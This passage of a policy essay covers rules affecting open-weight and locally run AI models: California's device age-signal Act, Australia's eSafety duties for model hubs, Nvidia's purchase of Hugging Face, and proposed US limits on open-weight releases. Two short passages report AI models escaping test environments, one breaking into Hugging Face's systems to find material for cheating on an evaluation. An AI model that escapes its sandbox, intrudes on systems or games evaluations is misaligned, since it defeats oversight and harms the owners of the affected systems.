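The amended Act may or may not cover **a command-line runtime** such as llama.cpp. It excludes the runtime when it is a component of another program. When people download it as a separate program, the answer depends on where they get it. GitHub and command-line package managers distribute programs from many developers to the public, which fits the definition of an app store quite well. The text isn't limited to stores that sell things or to stores of a certain size, though legislators probably had Apple's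 and Google's stores in mind. Someone who builds llama.cpp from its source code hasn't downloaded an application.

**A volunteer-made operating system** is exempt if its licence qualifies. A system with no account setup feature doesn't have to ask for an age, whatever its licence. Apps on these computers usually won't receive an age bracket, and the law treats a developer as knowing a user's age only if they receive one. The exemption probably weakens the law only slightly, because far more people use Windows, macOS and phones, and the age signal system can't detect a false birth date on those either.

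A model hub that offers only weights doesn't seem to be an app store under the Act, because weights can't run without a runtime. Some publishers combine weights and a runtime in one file that a user can run directly, and that looks much more like an application.

### Whether a device signal is better than a face scan

When the Assembly first passed her bill in June 2025, Wicks called it a "scalable, privacy-first approach", according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025). Her claim is fairly convincing when the alternative is Persona. Under the bill, an adult enters a birth date once, and each app learns only that the main user is 18 or over. No contractor receives an image of their face or passport that could later leak.

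EFF stopped opposing the amendment but still objects to the Act. In its May letter, it argued that the rule covers every app in a store, including dictionaries and maps, and that people of different ages in poorer households may share one device. It also argued that fear of liability would push companies into checking documents anyway. The amended Act partly addresses the last two points. It imposes no liability when someone other than the main user opens an app on a shared device, and its good-faith protection gives developers less reason to demand a passport, though the Act doesn't stop a cautious company from asking for one.

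The Act's main weakness is that it depends on an honest answer. In the BMG Research survey of British children, those who had bypassed an age check had usually bypassed a simple one, such as a date-of-birth box. California's box is somewhat better, because a parent will often fill it in and the answer then applies to every app from a store. But for a teenager who sets up their own computer, it works much like the boxes already on websites.

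An "18 and over" signal based only on what somebody typed probably also isn't enough in New York, which doesn't let an operator accept a user's word that they are an adult.

Texas and Utah each passed an App Store Accountability Act in 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025) compares them with California's law. Both acts focus on app stores, so they have even less to do with a program that someone downloads from a website than California's law does.

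### What Australia requires of a model hub

Australia regulates the sites that supply models. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) has a separate category called "model distribution platform". A service falls into this category if one of its purposes is to make machine-learning models available and users can upload models to it. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024 and also applies to foreign services, to the extent that people in Australia use them.

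The standard is not an age rule. It deals with material that is illegal or close to it whatever the user's age: child sexual exploitation, the promotion of terrorism, extreme violence, and detailed instruction in crime or illegal drug use. A model hub has to do the following:

- Its terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.
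- The terms must also let the hub suspend users and restrict or delete models, and the hub must enforce them when it becomes aware of a breach.
- If the hub learns that someone has used one of its models to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model.
- It must have systems that deter and disrupt attempts to use the service for this material.
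- It must give Australian users a way to report problems, investigate the reports and tell people the outcome.
- It must notify the police if material on the service suggests a serious and immediate threat to someone in Australia.

The meaning of "appropriate" depends partly on the hub's size and reach. Unlike many other services, hubs don't have to assess their risks in advance. According to *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024), eSafety also dropped some proposed duties for hubs, including rules on safety staff and investment in safety technology, after hearing that some obligations were disproportionate and infeasible.

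The most important duties begin only when the hub becomes aware of a problem, and it can't see what people do with a model at home. Under the standard, material that someone generates with a downloaded model and doesn't store on the hub is not part of the hub's service, but the hub's reporting tool must accept complaints about it. A hub will usually find out about misuse from victims, police, researchers or the regulator.

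eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) is a separate industry code for material that is legal for adults but unsuitable for children, such as pornography. It includes age-check measures for services that can generate this material, a category that can include companion chatbots. Model hubs have only five duties under the code. They must tell customers to obey Australian content law, act against those who don't, give users a way to contact them, answer eSafety promptly and report on their compliance when asked.

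None of these involves checking the age of someone who downloads a model. A hub stays in the less strict category even if visitors can use a model on its site to generate restricted material. The code's rules are therefore much stricter for a companion chatbot than for a site that supplies the weights for one.

### GitHub's argument with the regulator

In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub by email that it was a model distribution platform, even though developers use GitHub mainly to store and share code. eSafety (2026) later released the emails.

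GitHub answered that distributing models wasn't one of its purposes. It blocks files larger than 100 mebibytes (about 105 MB), and its separate tool for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 gibibytes per file.

eSafety didn't accept this. It replied in June that providing models need only be *a* purpose of the service, not the main one, and that users could upload a model in several pieces. A service can allow something for which it is badly suited. eSafety seems to be right about the wording, although a 4.5 GB model would need 43 separate files under GitHub's ordinary limit. eSafety asked GitHub to confirm that it would comply.

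GitHub still disagreed, pointing out that users can't upload models to its Marketplace, which offers a small selection of them. It also doubted that it could enforce many of the rules, because it doesn't run the models and can't detect their misuse. It said it would welcome more discussion of its classification.

In its reply, eSafety interprets "models" to include code for using models hosted elsewhere. That description fits llama.cpp, whose code is on GitHub. eSafety didn't mention llama.cpp or ask GitHub to remove any runtime. But if its reading is correct, a hub's duties could cover the software that runs models as well as the weights.

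The emails also show how hard it is to remove a model for good. eSafety was concerned about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model whose training data had included child sexual abuse material and which people had used to create more. eSafety wrote that the original may have disappeared from GitHub, but that it understood the same or substantially the same model was still available there.

### What Hugging Face changed

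eSafety had similar concerns about Hugging Face. It said Australians had downloaded models from hubs like Hugging Face and used them to create child sexual exploitation material, some of which depicted real children and survivors of abuse. Hugging Face had also hosted models for "nudifying" photographs, which people had used against Australian school students.

eSafety (2025) announced in November that Hugging Face had changed its terms of service after warnings from the regulator. All account holders must now take steps to minimise the risks of the models they upload, specifically to prevent people from using them to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face must enforce this rule when it becomes aware of a breach. If it fails to take appropriate action, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

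The change was modest. The standard had required such a term for about eleven months, and Hugging Face agreed to it without a penalty. The new term applies to people who upload models, not those who download them, and it doesn't introduce an age check. An established developer that already filters its training data may have little else to do. Someone who uploads a model built for nudifying photographs can't comply, and Hugging Face now has an explicit reason to remove the model. In its announcement, eSafety didn't say how many models, if any, Hugging Face had removed under the new term.

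Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, compared model hubs to app stores and called them gatekeepers. The comparison works for new downloads, since a hub, like a store, can refuse to supply a file. It works less well after the download, because a model doesn't need the developer's servers or store updates that an app often depends on.

### Civitai and the companies that process its payments

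A hub may respond to regulation by leaving a country. In July 2025, just before Britain's new child-safety duties took effect, Civitai, an American hub best known for image-generation models, blocked visitors from Britain, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act. The block applied even to adults and harmless models. Like Pornhub's blocks in American states, it depended on location, so a VPN might get round it.

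Payment companies had already pressured Civitai that spring. Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content in April, but its card processor objected to AI-generated explicit material and stopped serving it in May. Civitai then banned models made to imitate real people. Many people will think that ban was right, since such models are widely used to make fake sexual images. But unlike a regulator, a payment company can set rules for customers in every country at once, without a public consultation or a right of appeal. A hub that loses its income may have to close even if every download is free.

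### Which copies the rules can reach

The table follows the steps someone takes to run a model at home and shows where the California and Australian rules could affect them.

| Step | California's Act | Australia's rules for hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a Windows PC, a Mac or a phone | The operating system asks for the main user's age | No effect |
| Setting up a computer with open-source Linux | Usually exempt | No effect |
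| Installing a chat program from an app store | The developer must request an age bracket | No effect |
| Downloading a chat program from its maker's website | Probably no effect | No effect |
| Downloading weights from a hub | Probably no effect | The hub may have restricted or removed the model, but needn't check ages |
| Copying weights from another computer | No effect | No effect |
| Using a saved model offline | Only if the program has requested a bracket | No effect |

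Under California's Act, an app that runs a model offline could read the user's age bracket from the device and turn off companion characters for a 14-year-old, without an account or a server. The age checks on ChatGPT and Claude can't do this. The app wouldn't have to report anything to anyone, which should also suit adults who use local models for privacy. The Act is most likely to benefit children who install a mainstream app on a phone or family computer that a parent has set up.

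The Act has much less effect on software that people already have. Its July 2027 deadline covers many existing apps, but a developer can add the request for an age signal only through an update. Someone who keeps an older version of a desktop program, or keeps the computer offline, will still be using software without that request.

Australia's rules have a similar gap, because a hub can't recall copies that people already hold. OpenAI's larger open-weight model is downloaded about three million times a month. If a hub removed a model that popular after six months, it would already have been downloaded about 18 million times, though some of those downloads would be repeats by the same people or automated systems.

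Removal is more useful against specialised models that few people have. If a hub acts soon after someone uploads a nudifying model, it may stop most of the people who would have found it by searching from getting it. Removing such models does little harm to adults who want an ordinary chatbot without an age check.

Such rules would affect self-hosting more if a hub applied them broadly, for example by asking every visitor's age or removing any model that might produce adult material. Neither California nor Australia requires that, but a large hub could do it everywhere to avoid legal trouble. LM Studio and llama.cpp both fetch models from Hugging Face, so a policy change there would affect many people who think of their models as independent of any company.

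## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face. Regulators still have to approve the purchase. If it goes through, one company will own the main source of open-weight models, employ the developers of a leading runtime and make many of the graphics cards that people run the models on. Models that people have already downloaded would be unaffected, but new ones could become easier or harder to get.

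### The price and the promises

Nvidia announced a price of $12,930,300,000. About $11.9 billion will go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to about $1 billion to a share scheme to retain its staff, according to the summary of Nvidia's securities filing in Artificial Studio's *Nvidia bought Hugging Face and promised not to touch it. In writing* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

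Nvidia says more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The business is small, with revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Estrada (2026) calculates that Nvidia is paying about 86 times that, and concludes that Nvidia wants Hugging Face's position at the centre of open-source AI more than its current sales.

Nvidia made four promises about how it will run the hub:

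- It will keep the platform open, consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices.
- Model makers and users can go on uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
- The hub will continue to support other companies' chips.
- Nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build on Hugging Face or deploy a model through it.

The first three promises are in the securities filing and the last is in the public announcement. A company that misleads investors in a filing risks legal trouble, so a promise there carries more weight than one in a blog post. But the filing isn't a contract with the hub's users, who probably couldn't enforce it if Nvidia changed its plans in 2029. The reference to existing practices also allows any restriction that Hugging Face already applies.

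Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had personally championed open models, so his sudden resignation on 11 November raised doubts about the company's strategy. Clément Delangue, who co-founded and runs Hugging Face, responded by reaffirming his commitment to open-source AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks the promises, noted that the three in the filing still stood but attributed the fourth to Huang personally. The fourth is also in the announcement on Nvidia's own site, so it was not his alone. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he returned to the job on 1 December.

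### Why Hugging Face looked for a buyer

Delangue initiated the talks with Huang. He told CNBC that Hugging Face had concluded over the summer that open-source AI was at a turning point and needed more resources, scale and visibility than the company could generate alone. He wants to increase its users from 18 million to 100 million. Huang confirmed other bidders, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) names Salesforce as one company that reportedly wanted to buy Hugging Face.

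In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information to help them cheat on an evaluation. Delangue said the company responded using Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model because it couldn't use proprietary models for the job. He and Huang presented this as an argument for open models, which let many defenders work with the same technology as the attackers.

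The sale was a reversal for Hugging Face. In 2025 it had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*). The company was close to making a profit, so it doesn't seem to have needed a financial rescue. Delangue had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, according to HotHardware's *It's Official*.

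Delangue responded on a press call that power already lies with the companies that sell access to proprietary models, and that a stronger open hub gives them competition, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. He has a point about competition between hosted and open-weight models. But people who choose open-weight models partly to avoid depending on one company would still get most of them from a site owned by one very powerful company.

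### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking how the purchase would affect competition, and whether it would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the hub to hurt rivals (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, but CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry (EconoTimes, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*, 2026). The department declined to comment.

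The questions run alongside a longer investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its stakes in other firms and whether it has pressured customers. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language summary of the Reuters report by 鲍, adds that officials have reviewed Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep access to that software open, so SchedMD's users will see how Nvidia treats such a promise before Hugging Face's users do.

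The department's inquiry doesn't mean it will try to stop the sale. By 29 October it had announced neither a challenge nor a "second request", the formal demand for more information that begins an in-depth merger review, according to the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*). On 4 December Nvidia still needed clearance and was still aiming to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Delangue said the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan.

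In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a chip designer, as Vanian (2021) reported in *Federal Trade Commission sues Nvidia to block its $40 billion Arm acquisition*. Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, by the Italian software company noze, explains that this is an imperfect precedent for the Hugging Face purchase because Nvidia's competitors needed Arm's designs to make their chips, whereas Hugging Face distributes models that run on chips those competitors have already made.

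The technology site The Register still wants regulators to block the purchase. It compares Nvidia to a carmaker buying both the main channel for distributing fuel and the main system for training mechanics, according to *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), from the Chinese site 虎嗅网. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's hold, because a self-hoster needs to download a model only once, whereas a driver needs fuel every week.

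Regulators could also approve the purchase with conditions. noze notes that in such cases they usually ask for interoperability and equal access, which would make some of Nvidia's promises enforceable. Such conditions would mainly protect rival chipmakers and cloud companies. They might help a home user with an AMD card, but they probably wouldn't guarantee downloads without an account.

### One owner for the hub and the runtime

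In February 2026, seven months before the sale, the team behind llama.cpp joined Hugging Face. The move matters more to home users than to most of the hub's corporate customers, who can choose among runtimes built for servers. LM Studio relies on both the hub and llama.cpp, but its users may not notice that the site supplying the weights and the team writing the runtime belong to the same company.

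Having the same owner for the hub and the runtime can speed up support for new models. A new model often needs changes to the runtime before it works, and a team with steady salaries and early access to new models can make them sooner. The danger is that one policy change could affect both downloading and running models. If the runtime had a different owner, a team unhappy with the hub's new rules could make its program download models from elsewhere by default, which would be harder for employees of the hub's owner.

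Stripe, the payments company, recently bought another AI intermediary, OpenRouter, for more than $7 billion, according to Nolan. OpenRouter gives developers one account through which they can use hosted models from many companies. Like Hugging Face, it had been useful partly because it didn't belong to a large model maker or chipmaker. But OpenRouter handles every request its customers make, so its owner can change the price or terms at any time, whereas Hugging Face is not involved when someone runs a model they have already downloaded to a home computer.

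### What Nvidia gains from open models

People who download a model usually run it on an Nvidia chip, in their own computer or a rented one. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to make open-weight models plentiful and free. Huang has said that these models drive half of the company's business, according to 虎嗅网. He was defending the purchase at the time, so he may have overstated the share, but Nvidia would have the same incentive if it were smaller.

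Nvidia also wants a wider range of customers. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the fund manager Jed Ellerbroek estimates that about 70 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which are developing their own chips. If thousands of smaller businesses ran open-weight models instead of paying those companies for hosted ones, Nvidia would depend less on a few customers that are becoming competitors. Jon Peddie Research argues that Nvidia doesn't need to win the contest between models as long as no other company wins it.

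Closing the hub would work against all of this. SiliconANGLE argues that Nvidia paid for trust and reach, and would lose both if it ran the platform in its own favor. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, made the same argument on the press call, saying the company was "incentivized and motivated to keep this open and neutral".

However, Nvidia has a much stronger incentive to keep the hub open than to keep it neutral between hardware makers. It benefits when someone runs a Chinese model on an RTX 5090, but gets nothing when someone runs it on a Mac Studio. It has every reason to let Mac owners download the model, because a hub with more users attracts more developers, but little reason to make the model run well on a Mac. The ways the hub could get worse for home users differ mostly in whether they restrict downloads or favor Nvidia hardware.

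### Accounts and age checks

Nvidia has promised that people can download the models they choose, but not that they can do so anonymously. Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to sign in and accept terms before downloading a particular model. Requiring this for every model would be a large change for users, though Nvidia could describe it as consistent with existing practice.

Nvidia would have some reason to require people to sign in before downloading. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told Axios that the hub will show Nvidia which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press notices. Download counts are enough to reveal what is popular, but accounts would add information about who is interested. Delangue's target of 100 million users could also encourage a sign-in requirement, since people who download without signing in are hard to count.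 But a sign-in page would annoy developers and break many automated downloads, and the hub's appeal depends on convenience.

An age check is less likely, because it would cost money and draw complaints without helping Nvidia sell chips. Neither California's device law nor Australia's rules require one for downloading weights. However, Nvidia, as a large public company, may be more cautious about lawsuits than Hugging Face was as a start-up, and asking for a date of birth is easy once people have accounts. There is no sign that either company plans to do so.

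### Removing models

The promise about uploading and downloading comes closest to covering removals, but it can't mean that the hub will host everything. Hugging Face already deletes models that break its rules, and Nvidia could tighten those rules and still claim to have kept the promise.

Nvidia seems more likely to drop a Chinese model because of political pressure than for commercial advantage. Nolan reports that Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 have added to concern in Washington about national security and the AI race. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell its most advanced chips in some countries, so officials have more influence over it than they had over Hugging Face. If they informally asked it to drop a Chinese model, refusing could cost it chip sales.

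Nvidia would also lose by agreeing to remove Chinese models, which are among the best that people can run at home. EconoTimes reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became the most-liked model on Hugging Face in September. Removing such models would reduce demand for chips to run them and send users to a Chinese hub. Huang and Delangue both signed a letter this year urging the government to support open models instead of restricting them. There is no evidence that Nvidia has asked for any model to be removed.

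### Search results and the rent button

Someone new to self-hosting may pick a model from the first page of results. None of Nvidia's promises covers the order of those results. An owner could change which models most people use by reordering the results, without removing any models, and outsiders would find this hard to prove.

Nvidia's own models compete for that attention. The company is the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models, though that is only about one in every 6,000 there. Gizmodo quoted an Nvidia vice president as saying that being the best platform for development leads people to "choose our platform, choose our GPU". Promoting an Nvidia model can therefore help sell chips even if the model is free.

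Hugging Face could also steer people away from self-hosting. It already sells hosting on Nvidia chips, and Nolan suggests that Nvidia could use the site to sell cloud capacity that it has guaranteed to buy but doesn't need. The site could make the button for renting a chip larger than the one for downloading the weights. That would be useful for a trillion-parameter model, but it would also push people to sign up and pay to run a nine-billion-parameter model that their laptops could handle.

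No evidence of such favouritism exists yet, but outsiders can use September's ranking as a baseline. If Nvidia's models rose to the top after the sale without a matching rise in independent test scores, users would have reason to suspect it.

### Download limits and fees

Nvidia hasn't promised that downloads will stay free or unlimited. But a charge for ordinary downloads is probably the least likely change, because it would raise too little money. Even if Nvidia doubled Hugging Face's revenue, it would take 43 years of sales, before costs, to match the purchase price. Morningstar's *Nvidia* considers the whole deal financially immaterial to the buyer. A fee that discouraged people from running models could also cost Nvidia more in chip sales than it raised.

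Tighter download limits are more plausible, because traffic costs money and a million downloads of a 13.5 GB model add up to 13.5 petabytes. Hugging Face already limits how many requests a visitor can make in a given time, with higher limits for people who sign in and for paying customers. Nvidia can afford the traffic more easily than Hugging Face could, so the sale may even postpone tighter limits. Such limits would mainly affect businesses with many machines. A household that downloads one model a month would hardly notice them unless they capped file size.

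### Better support for Nvidia's chips

This is the change Nvidia has the strongest motive to make. It has promised that the hub will continue to support other chips, but not that they will work equally well or get new features at the same time. Its promises also don't mention llama.cpp.

This kind of favouritism could arise without anyone deciding on it. Nvidia's engineers know Nvidia's chips best and have plenty of them to test on. If they began contributing more to llama.cpp, a new model might run well on an RTX card on release day and on a Mac or an AMD card some weeks later. Users of other chips would fall behind, though they would be no worse off than before. Because the code is open, Apple and AMD could contribute their own improvements, but the maintainers at Hugging Face would decide what to accept and when.

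Nvidia doesn't yet own the hub or employ the team, so it is too early for evidence. According to 鲍, the Justice Department is looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. That would be a harsher tactic than slow support for a competitor's product, but it is only a line of inquiry.

This erosion can at least be measured. SiliconANGLE suggests watching whether the documentation still treats other companies' chips equally, and whether Hugging Face's team still makes its own decisions about the hub. noze would check that model pages still allow instructions for any company's hardware, as the page for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 does for Huawei's Ascend chips. Home users can time how fast models run on their own computers. If, with each new model, Macs fell further short of the speed their memory allows while Nvidia cards didn't, the runtime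 would be a likely reason.

### What happened to GitHub under Microsoft

Microsoft bought GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018. Many developers worried about the company owning the site where its competitors kept their code. Microsoft promised that GitHub would operate independently and remain open to all developers.

Eight years later, anyone can still download public code from GitHub without an account, including code from projects that compete with Microsoft. Within months of the sale, GitHub also gave free accounts unlimited private projects, which it had previously charged for. Artificial Studio says the purchase didn't destroy GitHub but did lead a great many developers to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

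Microsoft kept its promise of independence for GitHub for about seven years. In August 2025 GitHub's chief executive announced his departure, and Microsoft placed GitHub under its AI division instead of appointing a successor. Microsoft has largely kept its promise of open access, although in May 2025 GitHub tightened its limits on requests from visitors who aren't signed in, including requests to copy a project.

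This is encouraging for people who only want to download models. Microsoft had a commercial reason to keep GitHub open, much as Nvidia has with Hugging Face, and it did keep it open. But this is only one case, and leaving GitHub was always fairly easy. Developers normally have a full copy of their project and its history on their own computers, and most projects are small. Moving 3 million models, some hundreds of gigabytes each, would be far harder, so Nvidia would have less reason to worry about dissatisfied users leaving.

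Few tools for self-hosting are independent of large companies as it is. For example, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has hosted the code for llama.cpp, a main runtime for home users, since the project began.

### What users could fall back on

**Saved copies** of a model can be used without anyone else's cooperation. A one-terabyte drive holds about 70 models the size of a 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B. noze advises businesses to keep the weights they depend on, note the exact version and verify the checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. The same advice suits careful home users, who should also save the runtime's installer and the model's instructions page. But saved models become outdated, and they don't help anyone who starts self-hosting after the rules have changed.

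A mirror is another site that holds copies of the hub's files. Hugging Face's software library contacts huggingface.co by default, but noze points out that a single setting, HF_ENDPOINT, can direct it to a different address, such as a mirror. Few people will change that setting until they have to. Among other checks, noze recommends testing whether the setting still works after the sale.

Mirrors often lack files that home users need. Volunteers make many of the compressed versions that fit on ordinary computers, and publish them separately from the developer's original. A mirror that copied only the originals would offer Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits per weight, which takes up 54 GB, compared with 13.5 GB for a compressed version. The user could compress it with llama.cpp's tools, but a beginner might give up. Users also have to trust whoever runs the mirror, unless they have a checksum from the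 original developer to compare. Mirrors also still depend on the hub for new models.

**Rival hubs** get new models directly from developers. Alibaba runs ModelScope, and llama.cpp's documentation explains how to download from it instead of Hugging Face. Ollama has its own library. Both are still centrally controlled, since ModelScope has to follow Chinese law and Ollama's library belongs to another private company, but a developer can easily publish the same weights in several places. Several analysts expect AMD, Intel and the large cloud companies to pay for alternatives, according to Artificial Studio. AMD and Intel were investors in Hugging Face, so they will receive some of Nvidia's money, which they could use for this.

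Any rival would struggle because developers publish where the users are, and users go where the models are. A new hub could attract the ten most popular models quickly, but gathering the thousands of specialised and compressed versions that make Hugging Face so useful would take much longer. Developers with a large following can do without a hub. Mistral, for example, released its first model in 2023 through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

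If the trouble were with llama.cpp rather than the hub, anyone could fork it, meaning copy its code and continue the work under another name. The open-source licence allows this, and Nvidia couldn't withdraw that licence for code that is already public. A fork would run today's models immediately, but supporting new ones would be harder because developers keep changing how their models work. For instance, most layers of Qwen3.8-27B don't use full attention, and a runtime can't run the model until someone has written code for the method those layers use instead.

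That work takes a few specialists who understand both the models and the chips, and several of the best now work for Hugging Face. Anyone maintaining a fork would need to hire some of them or find others as good. AMD promotes llama.cpp to its own customers and LM Studio is built around it, so AMD and LM Studio's developer would both have a reason to fund a fork.

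## United States proposals to restrict the release of open-weight models

A government can't recall a model people have already downloaded, but it can try to stop developers from publishing new ones. During 2026, American officials discussed controls on Chinese open-weight models, and members of Congress proposed bills that would let the government block dangerous models from any country. None of the bills is law. They target the largest developers, so they would probably have little direct effect on models small enough to run on a laptop, but they could have much more effect on which powerful models the public can download in future.

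### Talk of sanctions, and the July letter

The dispute began with Chinese models, which the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls the global default for open-weight AI. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that face export restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says that listing the labs would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence.

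Proposals to restrict the release of open-weight models returned in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling a rival's model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese labs that publish leading open-weight models. SiliconANGLE found no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's Mythos.

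The Entity List is poorly suited to this purpose because it mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 only receives a file. Sanctions could go further by penalising Americans who deal with the lab, but a person can download a published model from a third party without contacting its developer.

Nvidia organised an open letter against new restrictions, and its signatories included IBM, Mozilla, Microsoft and Meta. They argued that open-weight models support innovation and competition and give customers more control. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google joined days later, after people noticed their absence. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign.

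Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement that the company had never called for a ban, and that "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of powerful AI chips, prevent industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed.

Masnick rejects this as effectively a ban, writing in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He overstates this, because most of what people value in a home model doesn't depend on dangerous capabilities. But the same safety test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because its developer can't rely on filters.

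The companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with free ones, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run the free models.

### Why the government's reviews seem to leave out open weights

By August the Trump administration had a voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of advanced models, but it has published little about it. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, writes that the reviews apparently don't cover open-weight models. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models but thinks the lobbying went too far by also winning them an exemption from review.

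He points out that open-weight models can misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Cybersecurity researchers said that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. A company that uses such a model as an agent, giving it tools and a task, could cause harm without meaning to.

One objection is that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards, sometimes within minutes. In an example MacCarthy gives, Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models.

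That reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a hosted model can inspect a customer's training examples, refuse the job or close the account, whereas nobody supervises fine-tuning on a private computer. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model. OpenAI did something similar before it published its open models in 2025. It trained a version of the larger one to be more useful for biological and cyber attacks, and concluded that even this version didn't reach its threshold for high capability.

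A review of that kind measures what a malicious user could do with a model, rather than how well the model refuses harmful requests. It suits the dangers that worry Congress most, but would be of little use against manipulative AI companions, which need no rare knowledge to do harm.

### From the summer's bills to December's

On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for the biggest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws. The AI Kill Switch Act was due to be introduced the same day. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the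 House floor.

Senate negotiators were also working on a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

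In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Legislators can want more people to run American models and still want the government to test the strongest ones before release.

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

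| | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Trahan | Schiff |
| Who tests a model | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What release depends on | Meeting safety standards set by the government | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release |
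| Support from both parties | One Republican sponsor, Maloy | Obernolte has not joined the revised bill | None so far |

Like the GUARD Act, all three bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

### What a developer would have to do before publishing weights

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. If the government approves a hosted model and later discovers a serious fault, the provider can still switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 after the government restricted foreigners' access to it. Nobody can reverse the effects of publishing a model's weights, so a cautious official would want stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release, even if the law set the same standard for both kinds of model.

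The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earlier, with its evaluators testing models before companies used them internally and again before companies released them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

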